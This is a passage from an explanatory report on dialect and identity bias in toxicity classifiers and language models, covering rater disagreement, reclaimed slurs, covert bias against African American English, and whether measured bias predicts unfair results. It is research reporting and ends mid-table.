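These averages hide disagreements in both directions. For 12.4% of the comments, the two groups' mean toxicity ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. One commenter complained that a news story had not mentioned that a killer was black and the victims were white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control group did. Another commenter predicted that a man who had shot two police officers would be called mentally ill instead of a terrorist because he was white. All five control raters called this toxic, and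 none of the African American raters did. Perspective scored the first comment 0.38 and the second 0.78, closer to the control group's ratings both times.

These two examples come from the 100 comments with the largest differences. With only five raters in a group, chance would produce some full-point gaps, even between groups drawn from the same population. But chance less easily explains why 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned one of the identities, compared with about 50% of those on which the groups agreed exactly. How often large gaps appeared also depended on the question. Only 0.8% of comments had a full-point gap on profanity, and 0.5% on threats.

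Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each group's ratings. The one trained on African American raters' labels was slightly better than the control group's at ranking news comments by toxicity, but worse on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech. Both tests used labels from other annotators, so even a classifier that had learned a minority's view perfectly would lose points wherever that minority disagreed with those annotators.

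The study mainly covers text that mentions a group, with little on posts written in AAE. Outsiders also don't always err in the same direction. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that raters from outside the targeted group rated content about Black people as more toxic than group members did, but content about Asian people as less toxic.

### Reclaimed slurs

Disagreement is sharpest over slurs that some members of the insulted group have adopted for themselves. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and an anti-gay slur that they call the f-word. Members of the targeted communities judged whether each use was reclaimed, assuming the author belonged to the community, and whether they would want a moderation tool to report the post as hate speech. They answered the second question twice, once for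 an author from the community and once for an outsider.

For the n-word, annotators' answers depended heavily on who was supposed to be speaking. The researchers compared the share of annotators who would report a post with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. The average gap was 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was Black. Perspective received only the text and gave every post containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40, in effect scoring Black authors as if they were outsiders.

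Chance and Chang used the same 300 posts to find out whether newer systems do better. They tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective as a baseline. Each system had to classify each slur as reclaimed or derogatory. For systems that only produce safety verdicts or scores, they counted a flag as "derogatory".

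To compare these answers with the majority label from the community, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. If two raters agree on 75% of posts and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Across all 300 posts, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the b-word. On the n-word, only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04.

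About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after the researchers gave them definitions. WildGuard, which was designed to screen requests to chatbots rather than social media posts, flagged every reclaimed post. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, though its written policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people. As a group, systems built for moderation did no better than general-purpose models. None of the general-purpose models tested is among the leading ones of late 2026.

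The labels are a bigger problem for the audit. Chance and colleagues measured how far the annotators agreed about reclaimed uses, with a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two people. Agreement was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word, so the six people who labelled the n-word posts agreed no more than if they had labelled at random. The systems also did best on the b-word, where the annotators agreed most, and worst on the n-word, where they agreed least. A system's score near zero on the n-word may mean that it understands the word badly, or that the majority label was close to arbitrary. WildGuard's result is easier to interpret, because a system that flags every reclaimed post would look bad under almost any labels.

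Chance and Chang next tried a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory uses. For four systems, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of reclaimed posts that a system recognises with the share of its "reclaimed" labels that are correct. The score fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard could not be adjusted this way.

ShieldGemma's improvement shows why a higher score can mislead. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language was not a violation. But on posts with the n-word, the estimated probability of a violation fell almost as much for derogatory uses (0.13) as for reclaimed ones (0.15). The model had mostly become more lenient, which helps when most posts are reclaimed but also lets more abuse through. The definitions also strongly affected the models' explanations. "Reclamatory",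 a word from the new prompt, became the most characteristic term when models explained why they had called the n-word derogatory.

The longer prompt also told the models to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the community, while the short prompt did not mention the author. Some of the improvement may come from this information, which a real platform usually lacks, rather than from the definitions.

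### After Perspective

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, ending its part in this research. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access in February and will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 collections, so researchers can still compare new tools with it on those texts.

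Perspective applied one company's idea of toxicity to every site that used it. Whoever writes the prompt for a tool such as ShieldGemma chooses the definition. This lets a forum for Black users set different rules from a children's game, but each platform then has to decide whose judgement its rules should follow.

### Whose judgement should count?

The usual approach is to use the label that most annotators chose. A vote is cheap and cancels out careless errors, and a public site has reason to care how most readers react. But the outcome depends on who votes. African Americans make up about 13.4% of the US population. If a company picks three annotators at random from that population for each post, at least two of them will be African American for only about 5% of posts, and such a majority is even rarer on larger panels. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a critique of majority labels, cites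 an experiment in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of toxicity verdicts.

Members of the group concerned could decide instead. They are more likely to know what a phrase means, and they are the ones harmed when a filter gets it wrong. But people who know a dialect can still disagree, as the n-word labels show, and a vote among six community members can overrule a minority within the community. It may also be unclear which group should decide, because a post in AAE that insults gay people concerns both AAE speakers and gay people. The work can also harm the people who do it by exposing them to abuse aimed at them. Muhumuza and colleagues call for proper pay, clear warnings and mental-health support for anyone who takes it on.

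A platform can avoid both kinds of vote by treating its written policy as the standard, so that a false positive is any flagged post that breaks no rule. Users can read the rules in advance and appeal against mistakes. However, someone still has to interpret words such as "demeaning", and a precise rule can itself be unfair. If a platform bans the n-word outright, a filter that removes every post containing it has a false positive rate of zero for every group, even though most of the people whose posts it removes may be Black users talking to friends.

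The last option is to keep the full range of views. Hartmann and colleagues want toxicity scores to show how much people agree, and want systematic disagreements between groups to be recorded. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes approaches that include training a classifier on the share of annotators who chose each label, or on each annotator's answers separately. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) instead predicts how different demographic groups would judge a text. Recording who holds which view reduces privacy, since someone must store personal details about annotators and perhaps about the texts' authors.

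The main objection to keeping the spread of labels is that a platform must still either remove a post or leave it up. If 40% of readers find a post offensive, someone has to decide whether 40% is enough to remove it. Keeping the spread also did not make classifiers more accurate on disputed posts in Muhumuza and colleagues' tests. A model trained on majority labels classified 57.9% of these posts correctly, compared with 57.7% for one trained on the shares of each label and 54.5% for one trained on individual annotators' labels. The comparison is not entirely fair, because it scores models on matching a single label per post, and the third model averaged its predictions for all the annotators, which again gives the majority view the most weight.

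That third model did have one advantage. When it was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 50%, compared with 71% for the model trained on majority labels. A platform could use low confidence to send disputed posts to a human moderator. A moderator reviewing a post in AAE would need to know the dialect.

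## Judging a speaker by dialect alone

Unlike moderation tools, which judge posts, some tools judge the writer, for instance when an employer asks a language model to rate applicants or a landlord uses one to screen tenants. Race can influence these judgements even if nobody mentions it. Bias is overt when it appears in response to a prompt that names a group, such as a request to describe a Black man, and covert when the prompt only implies the group, for instance by including someone's words in AAE. A developer who tests a model only with prompts that name groups will miss covert bias.

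### From recordings to probabilities

The method for finding covert bias comes from 1960s sociolinguistics. In a classic matched guise experiment, one person who is fluent in two languages or dialects records the same passage in both. Listeners, who believe they are hearing two people, rate each speaker on traits such as intelligence or honesty. The voice and the content are the same, so a difference in the ratings must come from the language. Later experiments applied the method to AAE. In one, listeners heard a Black speaker give an alibi, and judged the speaker more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in AAE than when it was in SAE.

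Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, replaced the listeners with language models and the recordings with tweets. They called the method matched guise probing. It starts with a text in AAE, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and a version in SAE that begins "I am so happy". The tester puts each text into the same unfinished sentence: "A person who says ... tends to be". The model then gives a probability for every word that might come next, and the tester reads off the probabilities of adjectives from a fixed list. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

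| Adjective | Probability after AAE | Probability after SAE | Ratio | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2 | 1 |
| musical | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1 | 0 |
| intelligent | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5 | −1 |

A positive logarithm means that the model links the adjective more strongly with AAE, and a negative one means a stronger link with SAE. The score compares each adjective only with itself, so differences in how common the adjectives are don't affect it. Because the score measures a shift, it doesn't show which word the model would choose. In the table, "intelligent" is still more probable than "lazy" after the AAE text.

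One pair of sentences proves little, so the tester averages over many pairs and several wordings of the prompt. The preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives the formula for an adjective x:

association(x) = mean over all pairs of log [P(x | AAE text) / P(x | SAE text)]

Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in AAE for this, with translations into SAE. They also used 2,000 tweets in the two dialects that did not form pairs. For these, they first averaged the probabilities for each dialect and then took the logarithm of the ratio:

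association(x) = log [mean of P(x | AAE text) / mean of P(x | SAE text)]

The two formulas can give different answers for the same data. If a second pair gives "lazy" a probability of 0.1% in both dialects, the first formula gives (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The second gives the logarithm of 0.25 / 0.15, about 0.74, because it gives more weight to texts that make the adjective more probable.

Matched pairs isolate the effect of dialect. Unmatched tweets are closer to what a screening tool would receive, since two applicants rarely write the same thing, but a difference in results may come partly from the tweets' topics. Both kinds of text gave similar results overall, so Hofmann and colleagues mostly reported them together.

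### What models associated with AAE

The researchers tested 12 models, all now old: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933, in which Americans picked from a list the five adjectives they thought best described an ethnic group. For comparison, the researchers also asked the models explicitly about Black people and white people.

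| Source | Five strongest adjectives |
|---|---|
| People describing African Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People describing African Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2, race named | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| GPT-4, race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-2, dialect only | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
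| GPT-4, dialect only | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the overt stereotypes changed from mostly negative to entirely positive, while the covert ones stayed negative. The covert stereotypes also resembled old human stereotypes more than recent ones. GPT-3.5's covert ranking of the adjectives scored 0.47 for agreement with the answers from 1933, but only 0.23 for agreement with those from 2012, which was not significantly better than the chance level of about 0.16.

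Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans that researchers have recorded. The comparison is imperfect because people in the Princeton studies were describing a named group, and some chose "musical" or "religious" based on what they believed about its culture. A tweet about a bad dream gives a model little reason to choose either word. A closer comparison would have people read the same tweets and choose adjectives for the people who wrote them. The negative associations are much harder to dismiss than this comparison, since they appeared in every model.

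The researchers tested eight features of AAE, including habitual "be", "finna" for something about to happen, "ain't", and the omission of "is" and "are". Each feature on its own significantly strengthened the stereotypes, though by very different amounts, and texts with more of these features had a stronger effect.

### Jobs, verdicts and sentences

To test whether the associations carried over into judgements, Hofmann and colleagues replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average association with AAE was −0.046. If the measure uses natural logarithms, as is usual, an occupation was on average about 4.5% less probable after a text in AAE than after one in SAE. The average is small, but the order of the jobs followed a pattern, with psychologist, professor and economist among those linked least with AAE, and cook, soldier and guard among those linked most.

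For 65 of the jobs, the researchers had prestige ratings from a US survey, on a scale from 1 to 9. The association with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. Jobs with an association one standard deviation higher were rated about 0.4 points lower. The pattern was clear in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, but in GPT-3.5 the association accounted for only 2% of the variation and was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues attributed this to GPT-3.5's strong link between AAE and jobs in music and entertainment. They could not run the test on GPT-4 because OpenAI did not give access to all the probabilities.

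They also staged two imaginary trials. In the first, a person was accused of an unspecified crime and the model had to convict or acquit. In the second, the person had committed first-degree murder and the model had to choose between a life sentence and the death penalty. The only evidence was a statement by the defendant, which was one of the same tweets as before and had nothing to do with any crime.

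| Outcome | AAE | SAE | Extra cases per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% | 66 |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% | 49 |

Hofmann and colleagues left T5 out of the first trial because its vocabulary lacks the words for the verdicts. In the second trial, the base version of T5 did not fit the pattern, though the larger versions did. Otherwise, the difference held for every model. But these percentages do not show how often a model would have written "convicted" in reply to a question. A model may favour one of the two words whatever the evidence, so the researchers corrected for its probabilities when the prompt contained no statement. Invented figures show how this works:

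| Prompt | "convicted" | "acquitted" | Corrected ratio, convicted | Corrected ratio, acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 6.0% | 2.0% | | |
| Statement in AAE | 7.2% | 2.0% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Statement in SAE | 5.4% | 2.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |

After the correction, the AAE speaker counts as convicted and the SAE speaker as acquitted, but "convicted" was the more probable word for both, and a user asking for a verdict would probably have seen it both times. The correction is sensible for detecting the influence of dialect, but with it the trials mainly measured whether a statement made conviction more or less likely, rather than which verdict the model would have given.

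### Larger models and preference training

Larger models usually handle AAE better, and Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how well models of different sizes predicted text in AAE. But the larger models also showed stronger covert stereotypes than the smaller ones, even though their overt stereotypes were weaker.

Preference training had a similarly uneven effect. The researchers compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They measured the strength of a stereotype as the average association for the adjectives that people chose in 1933, minus the average for all the other adjectives. Favourability is the average human rating of the model's top five adjectives, from −2 to 2. The preprint gives these results:

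| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt, strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | yes |
| Overt, favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 | yes |
| Covert, strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | no |
| Covert, favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 | no |

When the prompt named Black people, the top adjectives went from "aggressive" and "loud" to "brilliant" and "passionate". When dialect was the only cue, they stayed about as unfavourable as before. This is good evidence that the training changed overt stereotypes far more than covert ones. The small increase in the strength of covert stereotypes could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that preference training made them worse. The comparison also involves only one pair of models, whose training may have differed in other ways.

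GPT-3.5, which had preference training, was the only model in the largest size class, so part of the apparent effect of size on overt stereotypes may come from preference training. GPT-3 was just as large in its class and had an overt strength of 0.135. This is less of a concern for the covert result, where GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly.

### Is it race or prestige?

AAE differs from SAE in prestige and in the race people associate with it. A model that rates AAE lower might be reacting to either. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University tried to separate the two effects in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, which won a best paper award at an AI ethics conference in October 2026. The title refers to the biblical story in which guards at the Jordan killed men who could not pronounce the "sh" in "shibboleth".

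Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight models, whose probabilities anyone can inspect, judged the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. The researchers collected more than half a million scores measuring how strongly each model associated the speaker with adjectives such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" or "shady" and "unstable".

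Nigerian Standard English is useful here because its speakers are mostly Black but it has high prestige in Nigeria, where the government, the national news media and much of the educated elite use it. Nigerian Pidgin has much less prestige there. If the models react mainly to race, they should treat both Nigerian varieties roughly as they treat AAE. If they react mainly to prestige, Nigerian Standard English should do about as well as SAE, and Pidgin about as badly as AAE. The change from tenant to roommate adds another test, because people often accept neighbours they would not want in their home.

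The models associated different varieties with different stereotypes, so the effect of dialect extends to newer open models and to housing. However, comparing these four varieties does not fully separate the effects of race and prestige. Both Nigerian varieties mark a speaker as foreign to an American reader, and a variety's prestige in Lagos may have little effect on a model trained largely on American and British text. Pidgin is further from SAE in grammar and vocabulary than Nigerian Standard English is, so a model may interpret it less accurately. The comparison also lacks a low-prestige variety whose speakers are mostly white. Hofmann and colleagues tested one, Appalachian English, and concluded that a general dislike of dialects could not adequately explain their results for AAE.

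A much smaller study suggests that a dialect's prestige in its own country gives it only limited protection from bias. Agbeleoba, in *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, gave GPT-4 four news texts, each in a standard version and in Nigerian English. GPT-4 rated the Nigerian versions as less professional and described their local features as "informalities" or "errors". Four pairs of texts are too few to show how general this is, and GPT-4 rated the writing, not the writer's character.

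### Dialects without a racial minority

Evidence from Germany shows that a dialect can attract bad associations even when its speakers are not a racial minority. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, took 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. The researchers then gave ten models prompts about two writers. Some prompts included a text by each writer, while others gave only a label, such as a note that the writer uses the Alemannic dialect.

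The models first had to assign adjectives to the two writers. All ten linked dialect speakers with negative traits. The models associated them with unfriendliness, although research has found that Germans consider dialect speakers friendly. The models then had to make choices, such as which writer should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which a stall hiring farmworkers. All the models made stereotypical choices. A stereotypical choice scored 1 and the reverse scored −1, so an average of 0.5 would mean that 75 choices in 100 followed the stereotype. DW, the German broadcaster, sums up the models' descriptions of dialect speakers as uneducated farm workers in need of anger management.

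Labels produced more bias than texts did, which seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues named a race, and developers train models not to make insulting remarks about races. A label such as "writes in Bavarian dialect" names a way of writing, which developers may never have thought to train models on. A model that avoids bias when a prompt names a race may therefore still show it when a prompt names a dialect. Results for AAE fit this explanation. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that naming the dialect made ratings of AAE worse, as did showing a model both versions at once.

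### When the user writes in dialect

A chatbot can also respond to its user's dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the effects of stating an identity and of merely sounding like a member of a group. They had two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a statement that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others put the instruction in AAE, Singlish (a Singaporean variety of English) or standard English. Each prompt had six versions, so the two models gave 26,628 answers in total.

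When the user claimed to be Black, the models refused more often, and their answers were less similar to the original Wikipedia sentences. When the instructions were in AAE or Singlish, the models almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to Wikipedia than with standard English. These answers were also more negative, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training teaches models to react to explicit words for groups but not to dialect, much as preference training did in the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5.

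It is unclear whether the dialect users got better or worse service. A user who gets an answer to a harmless question is better off than one who gets a refusal, but may also read something hostile that the model would have softened for someone else. The prompts were also artificial. The AAE version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", but the sentence to be completed was still in Wikipedia's English. The standard instruction had no greeting or request for help. The experiment therefore shows that models respond to a conspicuous imitation of AAE, but it shows much less about how they treat people who normally write in it.

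### Dialect or informality?

"Yo" is one example of a wider problem with these experiments. A tweet in AAE is often informal, and translating it into SAE may make it more formal as well as change the dialect. In the tweet about the bad dream, "cus" became "because" and "feelin" became "feel". Many white Americans write "cus" too. If models associate casual writing with laziness, researchers using matched guise probing could mistake this for a reaction to AAE.

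The simplest check would be to add a third version in informal SAE: "I'm so happy when I wake up from a bad dream cus they feel too real". If "lazy" became as probable after this version as after the AAE one, informality would explain the whole shift. Hofmann and colleagues ran a related check with noisy texts and found that a general bias against departures from SAE could not adequately explain the stereotypes. They also tested grammatical features separately, which helps because habitual "be" is more characteristic of AAE than dropping the g in "feeling". These checks make it unlikely that informality explains the whole measured effect, but it may still explain some of it.

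The German study is stronger on this point, because encyclopaedia articles are formal in any dialect. So is a University of Washington study of speech, which Schlosser (2026) reported in November in *Accent bias*. In interviews and tests, Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British ones, even though all of them read the same script. The speakers therefore couldn't differ in wording, spelling or grammar, though they could still differ in pace or clarity. Those differences may properly count in a test of spoken English but have little to do with the quality of an applicant's answer. The two studies show that models can penalise a language variety even when no slang is involved, but neither was about AAE, so they don't show how much slang contributes to the results for AAE.

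Poor comprehension is another possible explanation, but it is unlikely to be why a model calls a speaker dirty or lazy. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that language models recognise matched texts in SAE and other dialects as equivalent in meaning. A model that cannot follow a sentence might well call its author incoherent, however, and a model that understands the meaning can still misjudge the tone.

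### Inference and prejudice

Drawing conclusions from someone's dialect is not always prejudice. If a gardener writes that her tomatoes "be dying", a model should infer that she may speak AAE, because it needs to know this to understand her. Some inferences about a group are also accurate on average. German dialects are more common in the countryside, so a model has some grounds for guessing that a Bavarian speaker lives in a village. Hofmann and colleagues cite evidence that AAE speakers earn less than SAE speakers. A model that links AAE with cooks more than with professors may be partly reproducing real differences in employment.

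This weakens the occupation results more than the others. If we judge the model against real-world facts, we should expect some difference between the dialects, but nobody has worked out how large it should be. No such facts support "dirty" or "stupid". They can't support a verdict either, because a tweet about a dream is not evidence of a crime in any dialect. The adjective and trial results are therefore better evidence of prejudice than the occupation results, although the occupation task seems closer to what a company would really ask a model.

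Some uses of an inference would be unacceptable even if the inference were accurate. If fewer speakers of AAE were economists, an employer who marked down an applicant for that reason would still be penalizing her for other people's careers. Abdullah and Orji chose housing partly because strong anti-discrimination rules already apply to landlords, whatever they believe about the average tenant.

### From a probability to a decision

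Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that the bias he studied is in the probabilities of words and not in the final text, so ordinary tests of a model's answers miss it. That is a reason to examine the probabilities, but it also means that users may never see any effect, even when the prejudice is clear. For example, if "reliable" drops from 3% to 2% and remains the most probable adjective, the model will usually still call a tenant reliable.

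Small shifts matter more when a tool ranks people. If two applicants for a landlord's only flat are otherwise equal and one scores slightly lower because of her dialect, she loses the flat just as she would if the gap were large. The choices in the German study and the interview scores in the accent study are closer to this situation than adjective probabilities are, because the models produced a choice or a score. However, the German study used forced choices, which can make a faint preference look strong, as can the word-sorting test by Bai and colleagues.

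Hofmann and colleagues describe their results on jobs and trials as evidence of substantial allocational harms, but acknowledge that the details of the tasks are constructed. The trials have the form of a task, since the model receives an instruction and its answer can be worse for one group. But there was no defendant, and no court used the answers. Nobody can calculate a false positive rate either, because there was no correct verdict to compare the answers with. Convicting 62.1% of SAE speakers on the strength of a random tweet is hardly more defensible than convicting 68.7% of AAE speakers.

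The trials are best understood as evidence of inherent bias and of one way it could lead to task-level unfairness. Real use would involve much that the experiments left out. A legal tool would read a case file in which the defendant's own words might fill half a page. The evidence in the file could outweigh the influence of dialect, but it might not, particularly in close cases. An employer's tool might read mostly CVs, which applicants usually write in SAE, or it might read their social media posts, where AAE is far more common. A judge or recruiter could correct the model's recommendation or accept it.

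Evidence from systems in use is still scarce, but researchers can collect some of it without a company's help. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) presents a method that requires only the ability to send a chatbot questions. Its test of Rufus, Amazon's customer service chatbot, found lower-quality answers to questions in minority dialects of English, and typing errors in the questions made the problem worse. This is task-level unfairness in a real product. It doesn't show that Rufus had learned negative associations with speakers of these dialects, since a model can also give poor answers because its training data included too little of a dialect.

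In the late 1990s, housing researchers telephoned landlords about advertised flats, using SAE, AAE and Chicano English. Douglas Massey and Garvey Lundy ran similar tests a few years later. Callers who sounded Black got fewer viewings and less information, often before anyone had asked about their income. The same design would work on a rental platform that screens messages with a language model. Auditors could send pairs of enquiries that differ only in dialect and count the viewings offered. This would measure the result of the whole process, including any human review of the model's work.

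Researchers would still need to combine such an audit with records of what real applicants write. If most speakers of AAE already switch to SAE when they contact a landlord, the paired enquiries could reveal a large penalty that few applicants face. It would fall mainly on people who do not or cannot switch, while the others would avoid it only by hiding how they normally speak. Hiding an accent in a spoken interview is harder than leaving habitual "be" out of an email.

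## Whether learned bias predicts unfair results

The usual argument for measuring and reducing inherent bias has three steps:

1. Human writing contains social bias, and a model that learns to predict the writing learns the bias.
2. A model that has learned such a bias treats people unfairly when it does a job.
3. So anyone who reduces the bias in the model will make its results fairer.

Step 1 has good support from association tests and the dialect experiments. Researchers disagree about step 2, which *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) calls the bias transfer hypothesis.

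Step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone. Even if a learned bias causes some unfairness, a method for removing it might change the part that a test detects but miss the part that affects the task. Training on labelled examples for the task might also reintroduce the bias. Researchers have therefore tested the argument in two ways. Some compare many models to see whether the more biased ones also produce more unfair results. Others change the bias in a model and see whether its results change too.

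### Four groups and seven words

Cabello and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that a biased model can be perfectly fair. A population lives in four regions and has only seven words for expressing an opinion. Four of the words are the regions' names. People use these names only as insults, and each region's people insult only one other region. The table shows how often each group uses each word.

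| Writers | "northern" | "eastern" | "western" | "southern" | Negative word | Positive word | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northerners | 0 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Easterners | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Westerners | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Southerners | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A classifier learns from this population's writing to label text as positive, negative or neutral. It will learn that all four region names are negative, so it will be biased against every group. It will also label every word correctly, whoever wrote it, so it will perform equally well for every group.

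Suppose an engineer removes the bias against northerners by making "northern" equally likely under all three labels. Northerners never use the word, so the classifier works exactly as well for them as before. Southerners use it a quarter of the time, and the word no longer helps the classifier choose a label. If each text is a single word and the classifier picks each label with equal probability when that word is "northern", its accuracy for southerners falls from 100% to 75% + 25% / 3, or about 83%.

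How the classifier guesses affects the damage to southerners but not the result for northerners. Half of all the words in this population are negative, so a classifier that falls back on the most common label would still answer "negative" and lose no accuracy.

Removing the bias would help northerners as writers only if they used the word "northern" differently from southerners. Suppose northerners use it as a neutral word, in place of "eastern", and southerners write three times as much text. "Northern" is then an insult three times out of four, and the classifier always labels it negative. The classifier's accuracy is 75% for northerners and 100% for southerners. If the engineer removes the bias, accuracy rises to 83% for northerners and falls to 83% for southerners.

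Cabello and colleagues call this the In-Group Affinity Assumption, the idea that members of a group use words about themselves more often than other people do, or in different ways. They looked for support in the social sciences and mostly found the opposite. On Chinese social media, for example, some of the phrases that best identify young women are the names of male pop stars. Democrats on Twitter mention Trump and the Republican Party more than Republicans do. These examples concern how often people mention a group, and are weaker evidence about whether its members mean something different by the same word. Cabello and colleagues accept one clear case of such a difference, reclaimed slurs, but consider slurs too rare to matter in most applications.

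### Thirteen models

A thought experiment can show that bias need not lead to unfairness, but not how often it does. Cabello and colleagues therefore also tested 13 older models from the BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA families. They measured inherent bias in three ways, each based on how strongly a model associates "he" and "she" with 60 occupations. They measured fairness with sentences whose missing word people had filled in, such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to". By this measure, a model is unfair if its guesses match men's answers better than women's, or the reverse.

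The paper gives only the sign of each correlation, but the size can be calculated from the scores in its tables. If we ignore which sex a model favours, the correlation between its bias and the gap between the sexes in how often its top guess is right is −0.04, −0.03 or 0.19, depending on the bias measure. RoBERTa-base had one of the larger biases by one measure but one of the smallest gaps.

With 13 models, a result near zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.55 to 0.55. There was also little reason to expect a strong link, because a model's associations between sex and occupation don't obviously help or hinder it in guessing what men, as opposed to women, think Cal started to do.

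### Making embeddings more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues created far more cases to compare. They trained word embeddings with two algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and varied how biased each embedding was. In one method, they removed up to 5% of the training text, either sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or sentences that went against one. In the other, they adjusted the finished vectors, for instance by moving "she" and "housekeeper" apart. After each change, they ran the association test, trained a program that used the new embedding, and measured the program's gaps in precision and recall.

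The programs did coreference resolution (matching pronouns to people) in English and detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For hate speech, the researchers compared abuse aimed at women with abuse aimed at others, and in Spanish they also looked at abuse aimed at migrants. Across hundreds of trained programs, they found no consistent correlation between learned bias and unfair results.

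Coreference with word2vec did show a moderate positive correlation, in both precision and recall, because the two tests were so similar. The association test measured whether career words were closer to male words than to female ones, and the coreference test measured whether a program could connect "she" with an occupation such as farmer. Moving "she" closer to career words improves both scores almost directly. The correlation disappeared with fastText, possibly because fastText builds each word from fragments. Changing one word also changes others that share its fragments, such as "child" and "childish", in ways that are hard to predict.

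For hate speech in English, less bias went with a smaller gap in recall when the researchers adjusted the vectors, but with a larger gap when they removed training text, and the two patterns cancelled out. In Spanish, the tests on gender produced no positive correlations and one moderate negative one.

Even the choice of algorithm affected whether precision was higher for abuse aimed at men or at women. Before any changes, English detectors that used fastText had 10 points higher precision on abuse aimed at men than on abuse aimed at women. With the same tweets and labels, detectors that used word2vec had 4 points lower precision on abuse aimed at men.

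The English hate speech results can fairly be criticized because associations with careers have little to do with insults. This criticism applies less to the test on migrants, which compared names typical of migrants and non-migrants with pleasant and unpleasant words and also found no general trend. However, tweets usually refer to people by their account names, so the embeddings had little data on such names.

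### Matching the two measures

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, tested whether better-matched measures would reveal a link between learned bias and unfair results. For each of 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, they measured how much its associations differed between groups and how much its task results differed between texts about those groups. With the original measures, 11 of the 24 correlations for toxicity and sentiment were positive and 13 were negative.

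One of the bias measures used pleasant and unpleasant words, although most of the tasks concerned toxicity. Cao and colleagues replaced these words with toxic and non-toxic ones and recalculated the correlations. The table shows each correlation before and after the change.

| Unfairness in | Gender | Race | Religion |
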